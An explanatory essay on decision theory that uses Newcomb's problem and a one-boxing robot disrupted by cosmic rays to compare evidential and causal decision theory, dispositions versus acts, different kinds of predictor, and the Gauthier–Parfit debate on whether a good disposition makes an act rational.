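# Counterfactuals about agents whose reliable dispositions could be disrupted by chance

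## Newcomb's problem and three ways to suppose a different act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, the agent considers each option and asks what would happen if it took that option. This question is usually easy to answer, but it becomes harder when the agent is almost certain not to take the option.

Suppose engineers build a robot that plays a game with two boxes and reliably takes only one. This standing tendency is its disposition. Perhaps once in a billion games, a cosmic ray (a fast particle from space that can flip a bit in a computer's memory) strikes its circuits, and it takes both. The ray is a disruption, meaning a chance event that makes an agent act against its disposition. Now consider a game in which no ray will strike and the robot will take one box. What would happen if it took both may depend on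 whether we imagine a ray striking it, a robot of a different make, or the same robot's program arriving at a different result. In Newcomb's problem, the game decision theorists most often use for such questions, the answers can differ by a million dollars.

### The game

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with a definite error rate. An agent stands before a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, has already forecast her choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected her to leave the clear box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor has gone, and nothing the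 agent does now will change what is in the box.

| | Predictor expected one box (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes ("two-boxing") | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, develops the point by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The chooser knows this in advance, so she might as well take both boxes without waiting for the signal.

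The argument for one-boxing is based on the record of past games. Nearly everyone who one-boxed won $1 million, and nearly everyone who two-boxed won $1,000. Defenders of two-boxing reply that one-boxing didn't cause the better result. Business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but their tickets didn't make them rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky to face a full box and would have won $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it.

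A machine can replace the human chooser without changing the table. In a version on the Constructor Theory website, a programmed automaton opens the boxes. With a machine, it is at least clear that the predictor could have examined the program beforehand.

### Two formulas

Under both evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should maximize expected utility. For each act, she lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability if she performs the act, and adds up the results. The theories differ on the meaning of "if she performs the act".

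In EDT the phrase expresses an ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the value of an outcome to the agent, and P(o | a) is the probability of o given a. By definition P(o | a) equals P(o and a) divided by P(a). Taking dollars as the measure of value, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, the sums are:

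- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. The agent would do the same with a much less reliable predictor, as long as its reliability exceeded 50.05%.

CDT puts the probability of a counterfactual where EDT has a conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

The boxed arrow stands for "if the agent were to do a, then o would happen". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed this way of calculating in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. Since the act does not cause the forecast, the probability that the box would be full if she one-boxed is simply the probability that it is full. The same goes for two-boxing. Call that probability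 p:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The 99% does not fix p by itself, because p also depends on what the agent expects herself to do. An agent who is nearly sure she will one-box should put p near 0.99, which makes the totals $990,000 and $991,000. An agent who is nearly sure she will two-box should put it near 0.01, and then they are $10,000 and $11,000. The gap is $1,000 in favour of two-boxing every time. (It follows that the robot in the example does not choose by this formula, or it would not be a reliable one-boxer.)

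Gibbard and Harper described the conditional version as measuring how welcome the news of an act would be, and the counterfactual version as measuring how well the act serves the agent's goals. One-boxing is excellent news about the contents of the box, but according to causal theorists it does nothing to put the money there.

There are other ways to write CDT. Lewis and Brian Skyrms, for instance, average over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the act, or about the factors that the agent cannot influence. These versions still need counterfactuals. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* reviews the founding texts and argues that all the founders endorsed a counterfactual theory. Even Skyrms, who distrusted subjunctive conditionals as ambiguous, accepted a counterfactual restatement of his own view once he had specified exactly what they hold fixed. According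 to Gallow, the founders differ over how to interpret the counterfactuals and over how much of what would have happened is determinate. Both differences matter a good deal for the robot.

### What a conditional probability leaves open

The contrast between the two kinds of "if" predates the dispute over Newcomb's problem, and the standard example doesn't involve choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) compares two sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. The example goes back to Ernest Adams, whose 1970 pair was about whether Kennedy would be alive today. Adams called one of his sentences justified and the other unjustified. As *Notes to Counterfactuals* points out, he did not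 think conditionals were true or false.

Schwarz illustrates the two kinds of supposition with another historical example, the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. In indicative supposition, which conditional probability expresses numerically, one adds this to everything one already believes and resolves the contradictions with as little change as possible. Hitler used no such weapons, so something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. In subjunctive supposition, the kind CDT uses, one starts from the world as it was up to 1944, changes it just enough for the weapons to exist, and lets events run on under the usual laws. Hitler then probably uses them, and the war may end differently.

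An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows why the indicative kind causes trouble for an agent making a choice. A sensible woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 on this ordinary occasion, with no such stranger nearby, she would have been $99 worse off. Conditioning on a surprising act raises the probability of whatever would best explain it, while the counterfactual is supposed to include only the act's consequences.

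It is less clear than the example suggests that we can suppose a different act without supposing an explanation for it, since something has to produce the act. Schwarz's recipe, which keeps the past unchanged and departs minimally from what happens, is the usual one in philosophy, but other recipes change other things. The name "counterfactual" can also mislead, since the first half of such a conditional may be true. The formula for CDT applies the arrow to every option, including the one the agent will choose. We have to suppose a departure from what happens only for the options she will not choose.

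### Knowing too well what one will do

An agent cannot avoid inventing such worlds, because choosing requires comparing options. A robot that calculated only the value of one-boxing would have no grounds for preferring it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that, in a deterministic world, a given decision procedure will select exactly one act. When it evaluates any other act, its calculations concern a world in which a deterministic mechanism does something it does not actually do, and somebody has to specify that world.

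People rarely notice this, since they are usually unsure what they will do until they have done it. An agent that knows itself well lacks that uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the problem with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, where money is all that matters. Suppose the agent is certain that it will not take the $5. Then P(taking the $5) is zero, so the probability of taking the $5 and getting any particular outcome is also zero, and the conditional probability in the formula for EDT becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by having EDT skip any act of probability zero, but that has an odd result in Newcomb's problem, where an agent who starts out certain that she will two-box never considers one-boxing.

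An agent that reasons by logical proof can go wrong in a worse way. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose the program proved "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It would then take the $5 and not the $10, which would make the statement true, because standard logic counts an "if" sentence with a false first half as true, whatever its second half is. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that when a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. So given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5. Its reasoning is valid, but it has a bad conditional about taking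 the $10, and because it never takes the $10, experience will not correct the error.

Isaac Levi would avoid the difficulty by denying that an agent who is still deciding has probabilities for her own acts, since he held that deliberation crowds out prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on CDT, James Joyce replied that an agent can have such probabilities while deciding, and that CDT doesn't need them anyway. The CDT formula does work without them, because it never divides by P(a), but this doesn't settle which situation the arrow refers to. Levi's rule, even if sound, also covers only an agent who is still deciding. The robot's engineers can read its program, know what it will do, and still want to know what two-boxing would have brought.

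If a cosmic ray gives the robot a one-in-a-billion chance of taking both boxes, the fraction is no longer 0/0 and EDT can assign two-boxing a value. But that value is based only on games in which a particle has just hit the robot's circuits, and it is doubtful that the robot should consider damaged circuits when it evaluates two-boxing.

### Three suppositions

When people talk about what would have happened, they can hold different things fixed. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the example of Caesar in command in the Korean War. One person might say he would have used the atom bomb, and another that he would have used catapults. Either remark can be apt, depending on whether the speaker has in mind Caesar's ruthlessness or his armoury. "If the robot took both boxes" also leaves open what stays fixed, and there are three main ways to settle it.

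*An accident intervened.* The robot's construction and the predictor's forecast stay the same, but a chance event just before the choice makes the robot's arm take both boxes.

*The robot had been a different sort of agent.* Its engineers gave it a two-boxer's disposition from the start, and the predictor saw that disposition when examining the robot.

One way is to suppose that *the robot's reasoning had come out differently*. The program is the same, but its calculation has a different result, both in the robot and in any accurate model of the robot that the predictor used.

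If the predictor judged the robot correctly and we suppose that an accident makes it take both boxes, the opaque box still contains the million and the robot collects $1,001,000. Under either of the other suppositions, the opaque box is empty and the robot collects $1,000. The robot gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing, so two-boxing would be $1,000 better under the first supposition and $999,000 worse under the other two.

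Neither of the suppositions under which the box is empty requires the robot's act to remove the money retroactively. *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, a forum post, explains that supposing a different agent means considering a version of the chooser who would have chosen otherwise, in a scenario with a different past. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this supposition as a guide to choice. They have the agent ask, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" rather than imagine deciding by some other process. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will display, but not quite certain, since a cosmic ray might have struck the circuitry.

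## Acting against one's disposition, and what the predictor foresees

In the cosmic ray story, the robot counts as a one-boxer even though it takes both boxes about once in a billion games, which makes sense only if a disposition can have exceptions. A predictor that relies on how the robot usually behaves will get the exceptional game wrong, unlike one that takes into account everything that is about to happen.

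### Coarse and total dispositions

A punctual person who misses one train is still punctual. Richard Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010), a philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, relies on this everyday sense of a disposition, which he explained in the discussion below the post. On his account, beliefs and desires are real patterns in a person's brain, but a description in those terms leaves out some of the brain's noise. Dispositions at this level are coarse, so a person can have a disposition to take one box and still, on some occasion, take two. Her total disposition includes the noise and settles what she does, so she can never act against it. People make choices under both descriptions, but we need the coarse kind of disposition to assess a disposition and an act separately.

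Chappell compared the noise to slightly unreliable firmware, the low-level software that operates a device's hardware, which occasionally fails to carry out the program. He did not want readers to picture a coin toss that the agent has written into its own source code. A predictor could discover such a coin toss by reading the program. But if the program always selects one box and only the firmware is unreliable, the program looks exactly like that of a robot with perfect firmware.

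One commenter thought that a coarse disposition was just a simplified map of the agent's decision process, and asked whether the map had to be right about 50% of the agent's acts or 90%. When the map fails, the commenter argued, the error is in the map, and calling the discrepancy a choice adds nothing. Chappell replied that a generalization with room for exceptions isn't inaccurate just because exceptions occur. This seems right for a robot, since its engineers can compare the program they wrote with what the circuits do. But a human brain has no separate program to consult, and the line between its plans and its noise may depend on how finely we describe it.

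To know what the robot's total disposition will be at the moment of choice, the predictor must know about the robot's surroundings too. A cosmic ray, unlike noise in the circuits, is not part of the robot, at least until it arrives. A predictor could therefore scan every atom of the robot an hour before the game and learn nothing about a particle on its way. And if the laws of nature leave some events to chance, then perhaps nothing that exists an hour beforehand determines what the robot will do.

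### Fragile glasses that don't break

Philosophers had the same trouble with exceptions when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest definition is that an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. A glass in protective packing seems to be a counterexample. It is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck, because the packing interrupts the process that normally leads from the blow to the breakage. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition.

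The philosopher C. B. Martin gave a different counterexample, which involves a device called a fink. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a fink senses any approaching conductor and makes the wire dead before contact. The wire is live now, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it, because the fink would already have removed the disposition.

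A cosmic ray could either mask the robot's one-boxing disposition or replace it. If the ray flips a bit in a temporary register, the arm reaches for both boxes but the stored program doesn't change. The disposition is only masked, and the robot will take one box as usual in the next game. If the ray flips a bit in the stored program, the robot may become a two-boxer for good. In that case it has lost its old disposition and is acting on a new one, so it isn't really acting against its disposition. A predictor who examined only the robot, before the ray struck, will be wrong about this game in both cases.

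A large number of cases might show whether a disposition is present, even if a single test can't. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the situations that fit those circumstances. Context helps determine which proportion is suitable. This gives Chappell a partial answer to the commenter who wanted a cutoff. No single figure applies everywhere, but a robot that one-boxes in all but one of a billion games would pass any reasonable test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such proportions are very hard to make sense of, partly because there are infinitely many possible situations. The objection seems less pressing for the robot, since the physical chance of a ray gives a natural way to weigh the situations.

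Interference that comes from inside is harder to assess. Sungho Choi holds that nothing internal to an object can mask or remove its dispositions. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, discusses Choi's example of Randy, a football player who drops the ball on his way to the end zone. On Choi's view, nothing interfered with Randy's disposition to score. Randy was disposed to score only some of the time, much as a fair coin is disposed to land heads in half of all tosses. Turyn agrees about Randy but suggests that alcohol is different, because intoxication is an internal state that seems to interfere with what a person can do.

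Choi would presumably say that a robot with Chappell's faulty firmware has a disposition to one-box with a probability slightly below one, and that a robot with perfect firmware has a different disposition. If internal masks are possible, however, the two robots can have the same disposition, which the faulty firmware occasionally masks. The cosmic ray avoids this dispute because it comes from outside the robot.

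### Whose choice is it?

Decision theory assesses choices, and an act produced by an accident may not count as one. Chappell thought this depended on when the accident happens. If it happens early enough, and enough of the person's usual capacity to respond to reasons operates afterwards, he saw no reason in principle why the act couldn't be her own choice, even if it surprised people who knew her.

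A commenter doubted that this could happen often. If the person's usual decision-making continues after the glitch, it has a chance to correct the error. The commenter argued that the glitch could therefore change the outcome only if the considerations on each side were already almost exactly balanced, which is unlikely. The commenter also saw little difference between such a glitch and a small random element that had always been part of the person's decision-making. The more the random element affects the outcome, the less accurate it is to call the outcome her choice.

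The argument about balance works if the glitch only slightly shifts how the agent weighs its options, but a glitch can also corrupt the information the agent reasons from. Suppose the robot uses the EDT formula and stores the contents of the clear box, $1,000, as a binary number. A ray that flips the bit worth 1,048,576 changes the stored figure to $1,049,576. The robot now calculates that two-boxing is worth $1,059,576 on average and one-boxing $990,000. Every later step works correctly on the wrong figure, so none of them corrects it, and the robot takes both boxes even though the options were nowhere near balanced before the ray struck.

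This robot took both boxes for a reason, although the reason was false, so by Chappell's standard it seems to have made a choice. Suppose instead that the robot has settled on one box, and the ray corrupts the command on its way to the arm. The arm takes both boxes, but no reasoning has favoured doing so. The clearest human case is a muscle spasm that knocks the second box into someone's lap, which we would say happened to her. A glitch just before the act is harder to classify, and much depends on whether it changed her mind or only bypassed it. Chappell's own example is a change of mind. He imagines an "unexpected and unpredictable" change of heart at the moment of decision, and he describes what follows as a decision.

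Only chance events raise this problem. Another commenter on the forum imagined a man named Adam who believes in one-boxing and often argues for it. A stroke has damaged his perception of space, so he always presses the button for two boxes when he means to press the button for one. A competent predictor will therefore forecast that he takes both. Adam acts against his intention, but he does what he is disposed to do in front of that control panel, so his act isn't a disruption in the sense used here.

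The predictor may not care whether the act was the agent's own choice. A predictor who forecasts which button gets pressed can ignore this question, and one who examines the agent's beliefs and desires will miss both a spasm and a late change of heart. The question matters more to anyone who wants to praise or criticize the act.

### The accidental two-boxer

Chappell's post was partly a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had imagined two players, Irene, who takes one box, and Rachel, who takes both. In Yudkowsky's account, Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which suggests that Rachel could have made the same choice. Chappell thought this misdescribed what Rachel wants. She would like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor is looking, so that the million goes into the box, and then to take both boxes without anyone having foreseen it.

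In the discussion he drew out the consequence. The vast majority of people who do well in Newcomb's problem will be one-boxers, because the predictor rewards a disposition to one-box. But the person who does best of all has that disposition and, by a fluke, takes both boxes. Nobody can plan to win this way, he added, since anyone with such a plan would have a two-boxer's disposition. He also held that the fluky decision is more rational than sticking to one box would have been. (The post supports this separation of dispositions from acts with the story of a man who is disposed to ignore threats and dies because of it.)

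One commenter in the exchange argued that in the standard version of the problem, a perfect predictor forecasts the player's choice rather than her disposition. On this view, if a stray bolt of lightning is going to switch her decision from one box to two, the predictor has already taken the bolt into account and left the box empty, and the player is simply unlucky. The commenter also argued that if players can choose against their dispositions, a perfect predictor can't be relying on dispositions, because then it would sometimes be wrong.

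The commenter's conclusion follows if the predictor is never wrong about acts. Chappell's predictor, however, sees the patterns that correspond to beliefs and desires, and the remaining noise sometimes confounds her. He drew the distinction between dispositions and acts for cases in which nobody is omniscient, "even about such local matters as the precise arrangement of matter in my head". He and the commenter can both be right, because they describe different predictors. The accidental two-boxer wins $1,001,000 from Chappell's and $1,000 from the commenter's.

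They still disagree about what the accident did. Suppose the predictor foresaw the lightning and left the box empty. A causal theorist will point out that one-boxing would have brought the player nothing, so taking both boxes still made her $1,000 richer. On this view, she should regret that lightning was on its way when the predictor made the forecast. The commenter thought that the choice itself leads the predictor to load the boxes in a certain way, and conceded that this still needs some causal explanation.

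Pruss (2010), in *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, divides the cases along similar lines. He asks whether the prediction might have been different if the choice had been different. If so, he suggests, the choice probably helps to explain the prediction, even if it doesn't cause it in the usual sense, and a causal theorist who is willing to count such explanations should take one box. If the prediction would have stayed the same, the two-boxer would have got less by taking one box this time, whatever she would have gained from being disposed to one-box. Pruss makes this suggestion tentatively, and most causal theorists would not accept the extension. But it means that a person can't say what the causal theory recommends until she knows how the prediction is related to the act. *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) also focuses on the predictor's method.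 It argues that the usual arguments for one-boxing and for two-boxing are both incomplete, and that considering how the predictor makes the prediction leads to a more complete argument, which supports a form of CDT.

One may doubt that anyone could foresee a cosmic ray. In the comments under Chappell's post, one participant objected that a perfect forecast of human decisions would require measurements that physics rules out. Others replied that the problem is interesting even if the predictor is right only 87% of the time, and that nobody has shown such a predictor to be impossible. Another comment described a perfect predictor for players who live in a computer simulation. The simulation is governed by a set of laws and a very long list of random numbers, and the predictor has both, so it could foresee even a cosmic ray. A predictor who reads dispositions is much easier to imagine in our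 own world, particularly if the player is a robot whose program can be inspected.

### Why the predictor's record doesn't settle it

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's success rate, which doesn't settle whether the predictor foresees what players will do or only reads their dispositions. Suppose half the players are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, and that in one game in a hundred a disruption makes the player do the opposite. A predictor reads every disposition correctly but knows nothing about the disruptions. Of the players who end up taking both boxes, 99% are disposed to two-box, and the predictor was right about them. The other 1% are disposed to one-box but were disrupted, and the predictor was wrong about them. The same holds in reverse for the players who take one box. This predictor is therefore right about 99% of the players who take one box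 and 99% of those who take both, which is the record in the standard story.

A predictor who foresees acts, including accidental ones, but makes a random mistake in one game in a hundred would be right as often as one who reads dispositions. The two differ in when they make mistakes. A one-boxer who takes both boxes by accident always finds the million if the predictor reads dispositions, but only 1% of the time if the predictor foresees acts.

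Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, reach a related conclusion by a more formal route. (Gregory Benford had worked with Newcomb, who told him that he would take just the one box, since there was no point in fighting a godlike being.) They write y for the player's choice and g for the predictor's guess. The joint probability of the two can be split up in two ways:

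P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations are ordinary probability theory, but they go with different assumptions about who controls which factor. A one-boxer, whom Wolpert and Benford call Fearful, uses the first equation. The predictor controls P(g | y), the chance of each guess given each choice, and the player controls P(y). If the guess always matches the choice, the player does best to make one-boxing certain. A two-boxer, whom they call Realist, uses the second equation. The predictor controls P(g), and the player can choose any probabilities for her own act, regardless of the guess. She then does best to make two-boxing certain.

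Wolpert and Benford prove that if the predictor is equally accurate whichever act the player performs, with accuracy above one half, then the player's act can be independent of the guess only if she is certain to perform one particular act. If she took both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the guess, no predictor could be perfectly accurate. They conclude that one-boxers and two-boxers are analysing different games, and that the predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant to their dispute.

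The result fits the robot. Because of the rays, the robot is never quite certain to take one box. A predictor who reads only the robot's disposition always guesses "one box", so the guess is independent of the robot's act. By the theorem, this predictor can't be equally accurate about both acts, and in fact it is right in every game except those with a ray. A predictor who foresees the act is right in every game, but then the guess and the act are not independent.

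Wolpert and Benford say this resolves the paradox, which seems too strong. It explains how each side's reasoning can be valid, but we still need the details of the story to determine which game the player is in. Their analysis also has only two variables, the choice and the guess, but many versions of the story include a third, the disposition that the predictor examines. Once we add it, a player can see a strong correlation between guesses and choices across the population, as Fearful does, and also believe that her own late change of heart has no connection with the guess, as Realist does.

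### What each predictor pays

To calculate the payoffs, let e be the probability that a disruption makes the agent do the opposite of what it is disposed to do, and take the simplest predictors, who make no other mistakes.

If the predictor reads only the disposition, a one-boxing agent always faces a full box. It collects $1,000,000 in normal games and $1,001,000 when a disruption makes it take both:

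(1 − e) × $1,000,000 + e × $1,001,000 = $1,000,000 + $1,000e

A two-boxing agent always faces an empty opaque box. It normally collects $1,000, and when a disruption makes it take only the opaque box it gets nothing:

(1 − e) × $1,000 + e × $0 = $1,000 − $1,000e

So disruptions help the one-boxer and hurt the two-boxer. If the predictor foresees the act, they do the reverse. A one-boxing agent that is about to take both boxes finds the opaque one empty, and a two-boxing agent that is about to take one box by accident finds the million:

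- One-boxing disposition: (1 − e) × $1,000,000 + e × $1,000 = $1,000,000 − $999,000e
- Two-boxing disposition: (1 − e) × $1,000 + e × $1,000,000 = $1,000 + $999,000e

A predictor might also know the odds of a disruption without knowing whether one will occur. If it bets on the more likely act, it behaves like a reader of dispositions as long as e is below one half. But an agent could exploit this predictor by using a randomizing device to take one box with a probability of 51%. The box would then be full every time, and the agent would also get the extra $1,000 in nearly half of all games. Commenters on Chappell's post suggested that the predictor could prevent this either by leaving the box empty for anyone who randomizes or by adjusting the reward to the probabilities.

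Leaving the box empty would be a harsh rule for the robot, since every physical machine has some chance of malfunctioning. It would make sense only if the predictor could separate deliberate randomness from unreliable firmware, as Chappell did. Under the other rule, the predictor might use a random device of its own to leave the box empty with the same probability that the agent takes both. A one-boxing robot then faces a full box with probability 1 − e, whether or not a ray strikes in this particular game. Its average payoff is:

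(1 − e) × $1,000,000 + e × $1,000 = $1,000,000 − $999,000e

This average is the same as with the predictor who foresees the act, and the two averages for a two-boxing disposition are also the same. But the results after an accident differ greatly between the two predictors. With a random fill, a robot that takes both boxes because of a ray still has a good chance of finding the million.

| What the predictor does | Average for a one-boxing disposition | Average for a two-boxing disposition | What a one-boxer gets if a disruption occurs |
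|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the disposition | $1,000,000 + $1,000e | $1,000 − $1,000e | $1,001,000 |
| Foresees the act | $1,000,000 − $999,000e | $1,000 + $999,000e | $1,000 |
| Knows the odds and fills the box at random to match | $1,000,000 − $999,000e | $1,000 + $999,000e | $1,001,000 − $1,000,000e, on average |

For any e below one half, the one-boxing disposition has the higher average in every row. With one ray in a billion games, the disruptions hardly affect the averages, adding a ten-thousandth of a cent in the first row and subtracting about a tenth of a cent in the other two. Nearly all the disagreement about the accidental two-boxer is in the last column.

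A commenter in the exchange with Chappell used the random fill to work out when a person should regret having taken both boxes in a lapse. Someone who could never lapse would be sure of $1,000,000. Someone who has just lapsed can expect $1,001,000 − $1,000,000e before she opens the opaque box. The two amounts are equal when e is 0.001. If e is higher, the commenter would bitterly regret the lapse, since it might have cost a million dollars. If e is lower, some theories that recommend one-boxing would allow her to be pleased, though the commenter would still have preferred to be incapable of lapses, because lapses lower the average winnings over all games.

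The calculation is correct, but it compares the player with someone who could never have lapsed. If we instead compare her with herself in the same game, equally prone to lapses but taking one box, the chance of a full box is 1 − e in both cases. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever the value of e, as in the calculations for CDT. So if the predictor responds only to the odds, her tendency to lapse may have cost her $1 million, but the lapse itself gained her $1,000.

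### The shielded robot

If the robot's engineers keep the winnings, these figures show that they should build a one-boxer, whichever of the three predictors they expect it to meet. They could also shield its circuits from every cosmic ray, and a shielded one-boxer would collect exactly $1,000,000 from any of the three.

If they are sure that the predictor reads only dispositions, the shield costs them $1,000e on average, because it removes the chance of a lucky accident. If the predictor foresees acts or matches the odds, the shield saves them $999,000e. When they aren't sure, let q be the probability that the predictor is one of those who respond to disruptions. Leaving the shield off is then worth

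(1 − q) × $1,000e − q × $999,000e = $1,000e × (1 − 1,000q)

This is negative whenever q is above 0.001. The chance of a ray affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better. The threshold is again the ratio of the two prizes. An engineer with more than one chance in a thousand of being wrong about the predictor should fit the shield if it costs almost nothing.

She may still hope that the shield fails. Once the predictor has read the robot's program, filled the box and left, a ray that made the robot take both boxes would bring her an extra $1,000. Fitting the shield and then hoping for the ray is consistent, because when she fitted the shield she had to allow for predictors who would have foreseen the ray. If she later became certain that the predictor had foreseen the robot's act, she would have to stop hoping, since a ray on its way would mean that the box was empty.

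The engineer might be tempted to remove the shield after the predictor has gone, to raise the chance that the robot takes both boxes. With natural cosmic rays, this would gain her at most a ten-thousandth of a cent. Aiming a particle beam at the right circuit could gain her nearly $1,000, but she would then have a plan for taking both boxes, and Chappell's remark about planning would apply to her. A predictor who examined only the robot would be fooled, but one who also examined the engineer would discover her plan and leave the opaque box empty.

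## Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

The engineers do well to build a robot that reliably takes one box, but it is less obvious that the robot acts rationally when it leaves $1,000 behind. The philosopher David Gauthier thought it is rational to act on any disposition worth having. Derek Parfit argued against this for years, and one of his counterexamples depends on a momentary lapse.

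### Two farmers and a promise

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each will do better if they harvest together, and the neighbour will help if she expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, where breaking a promise can't hurt him. Once she has helped him, he would gain nothing by helping her. If he always does what is best for himself at the time, he won't return the favour. She knows this, so she doesn't help, and they both harvest alone.

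Lying won't get him out of this, because Gauthier supposes that he is a poor deceiver and she is a good judge of sincerity. He has to be someone who really would help her. Gauthier's argument that he would then be rational to do so, which is set out most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), goes roughly like this:

1. A rational person aims to make her own life go as well as possible.
2. Other people can often tell what she is disposed to do, and they treat her accordingly.
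3. So a disposition to keep her word at some cost can serve her aim better than a disposition to do whatever is best for her at each moment.
4. A disposition is rational if no other would serve her aim better.
5. An act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.
6. So she can be rational to keep her word even when she knows that breaking it would be better for her.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth statement, which can be called the linking premise because it connects the disposition to the act. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) quotes Gauthier's slogan for the whole approach, "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions".

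The farmer's position is close to that of a player in Newcomb's problem. Greene (2013) argues in *Rationality and Success* that the cases used to motivate theories like Gauthier's all amount to Newcomb's problem with the million-dollar box already open. The neighbour corresponds to the predictor and her help to the million, which the farmer already has when he decides whether to pay.

Gauthier supports the linking premise by considering which plans a person can choose. To give a sincere assurance, the farmer must intend to help and believe that he will. He might give a sincere assurance and later break it, but he can't plan to do both. The best plan he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has a reason to help, because helping is part of that plan.

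Gauthier then imagines an objector, who he says might be Parfit. The objector agrees that the farmer would benefit from believing he will have good reason to help, and that the farmer should therefore get himself to believe it by whatever means he can. But the objector holds that the belief will still be false. Gauthier's early version of the argument was open to this objection. Parfit (2001) says in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier first assumed the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent, and then argued that this theory tells us to replace it with his own. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict, and if the self-interest theory is false, its advice about what to believe is irrelevant.

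Gauthier later dropped that assumption and argued for his theory directly. He also accepted that a demon could reward false beliefs about rationality without making them true. So it seems to me that the linking premise needs support other than its usefulness.

### Joe ignores a threat

In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island, and one threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* replaces them with two neighbours, Tom and Joe. Tom has a transparent disposition to carry out his threats, whatever the cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to kill them both unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that gives him an equally transparent disposition to ignore threats. The next day Tom leaves him alone, but later Tom has a mental glitch and threatens him again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb kills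 them both.

Nearly all of Gauthier's assumptions hold in the story. Tom can see what Joe is disposed to do, and Joe was sensible to take the pill. The only premise in question is the one linking a good disposition to a rational act. It implies that Joe was rational to ignore the last threat, but Chappell thinks ignoring it was disastrously foolish.

Some numbers show how both judgments about Joe can be right. Suppose that without the pill Tom would make 100 threats, and that giving in to each would cost Joe 10. The explosion would cost him 1,000,000. Let p be the chance that, after Joe takes the pill, a glitch will at some point make Tom threaten him anyway. Joe's expected costs are:

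- Without the pill: 100 × 10 = 1,000
- With the pill: p × 1,000,000

The pill is worth taking only if p is below 0.001. If p is 0.0005, for example, the pill halves his expected loss, from 1,000 to 500. One commenter on Chappell's post made the same point without figures, saying that Joe has to weigh the rational Toms he will deter against the irrational ones he won't.

Once Tom has made the threat, p no longer matters. Joe will lose 1,000,000 if he ignores Tom and 10 if he gives in. Even if giving in ruined Joe's reputation and Tom went on to make another 100 threats, Joe would lose only 1,010 in total. The calculation that justified taking the pill averages over all the ways things might have gone, most of which involve no glitch, but Joe now knows that there has been one.

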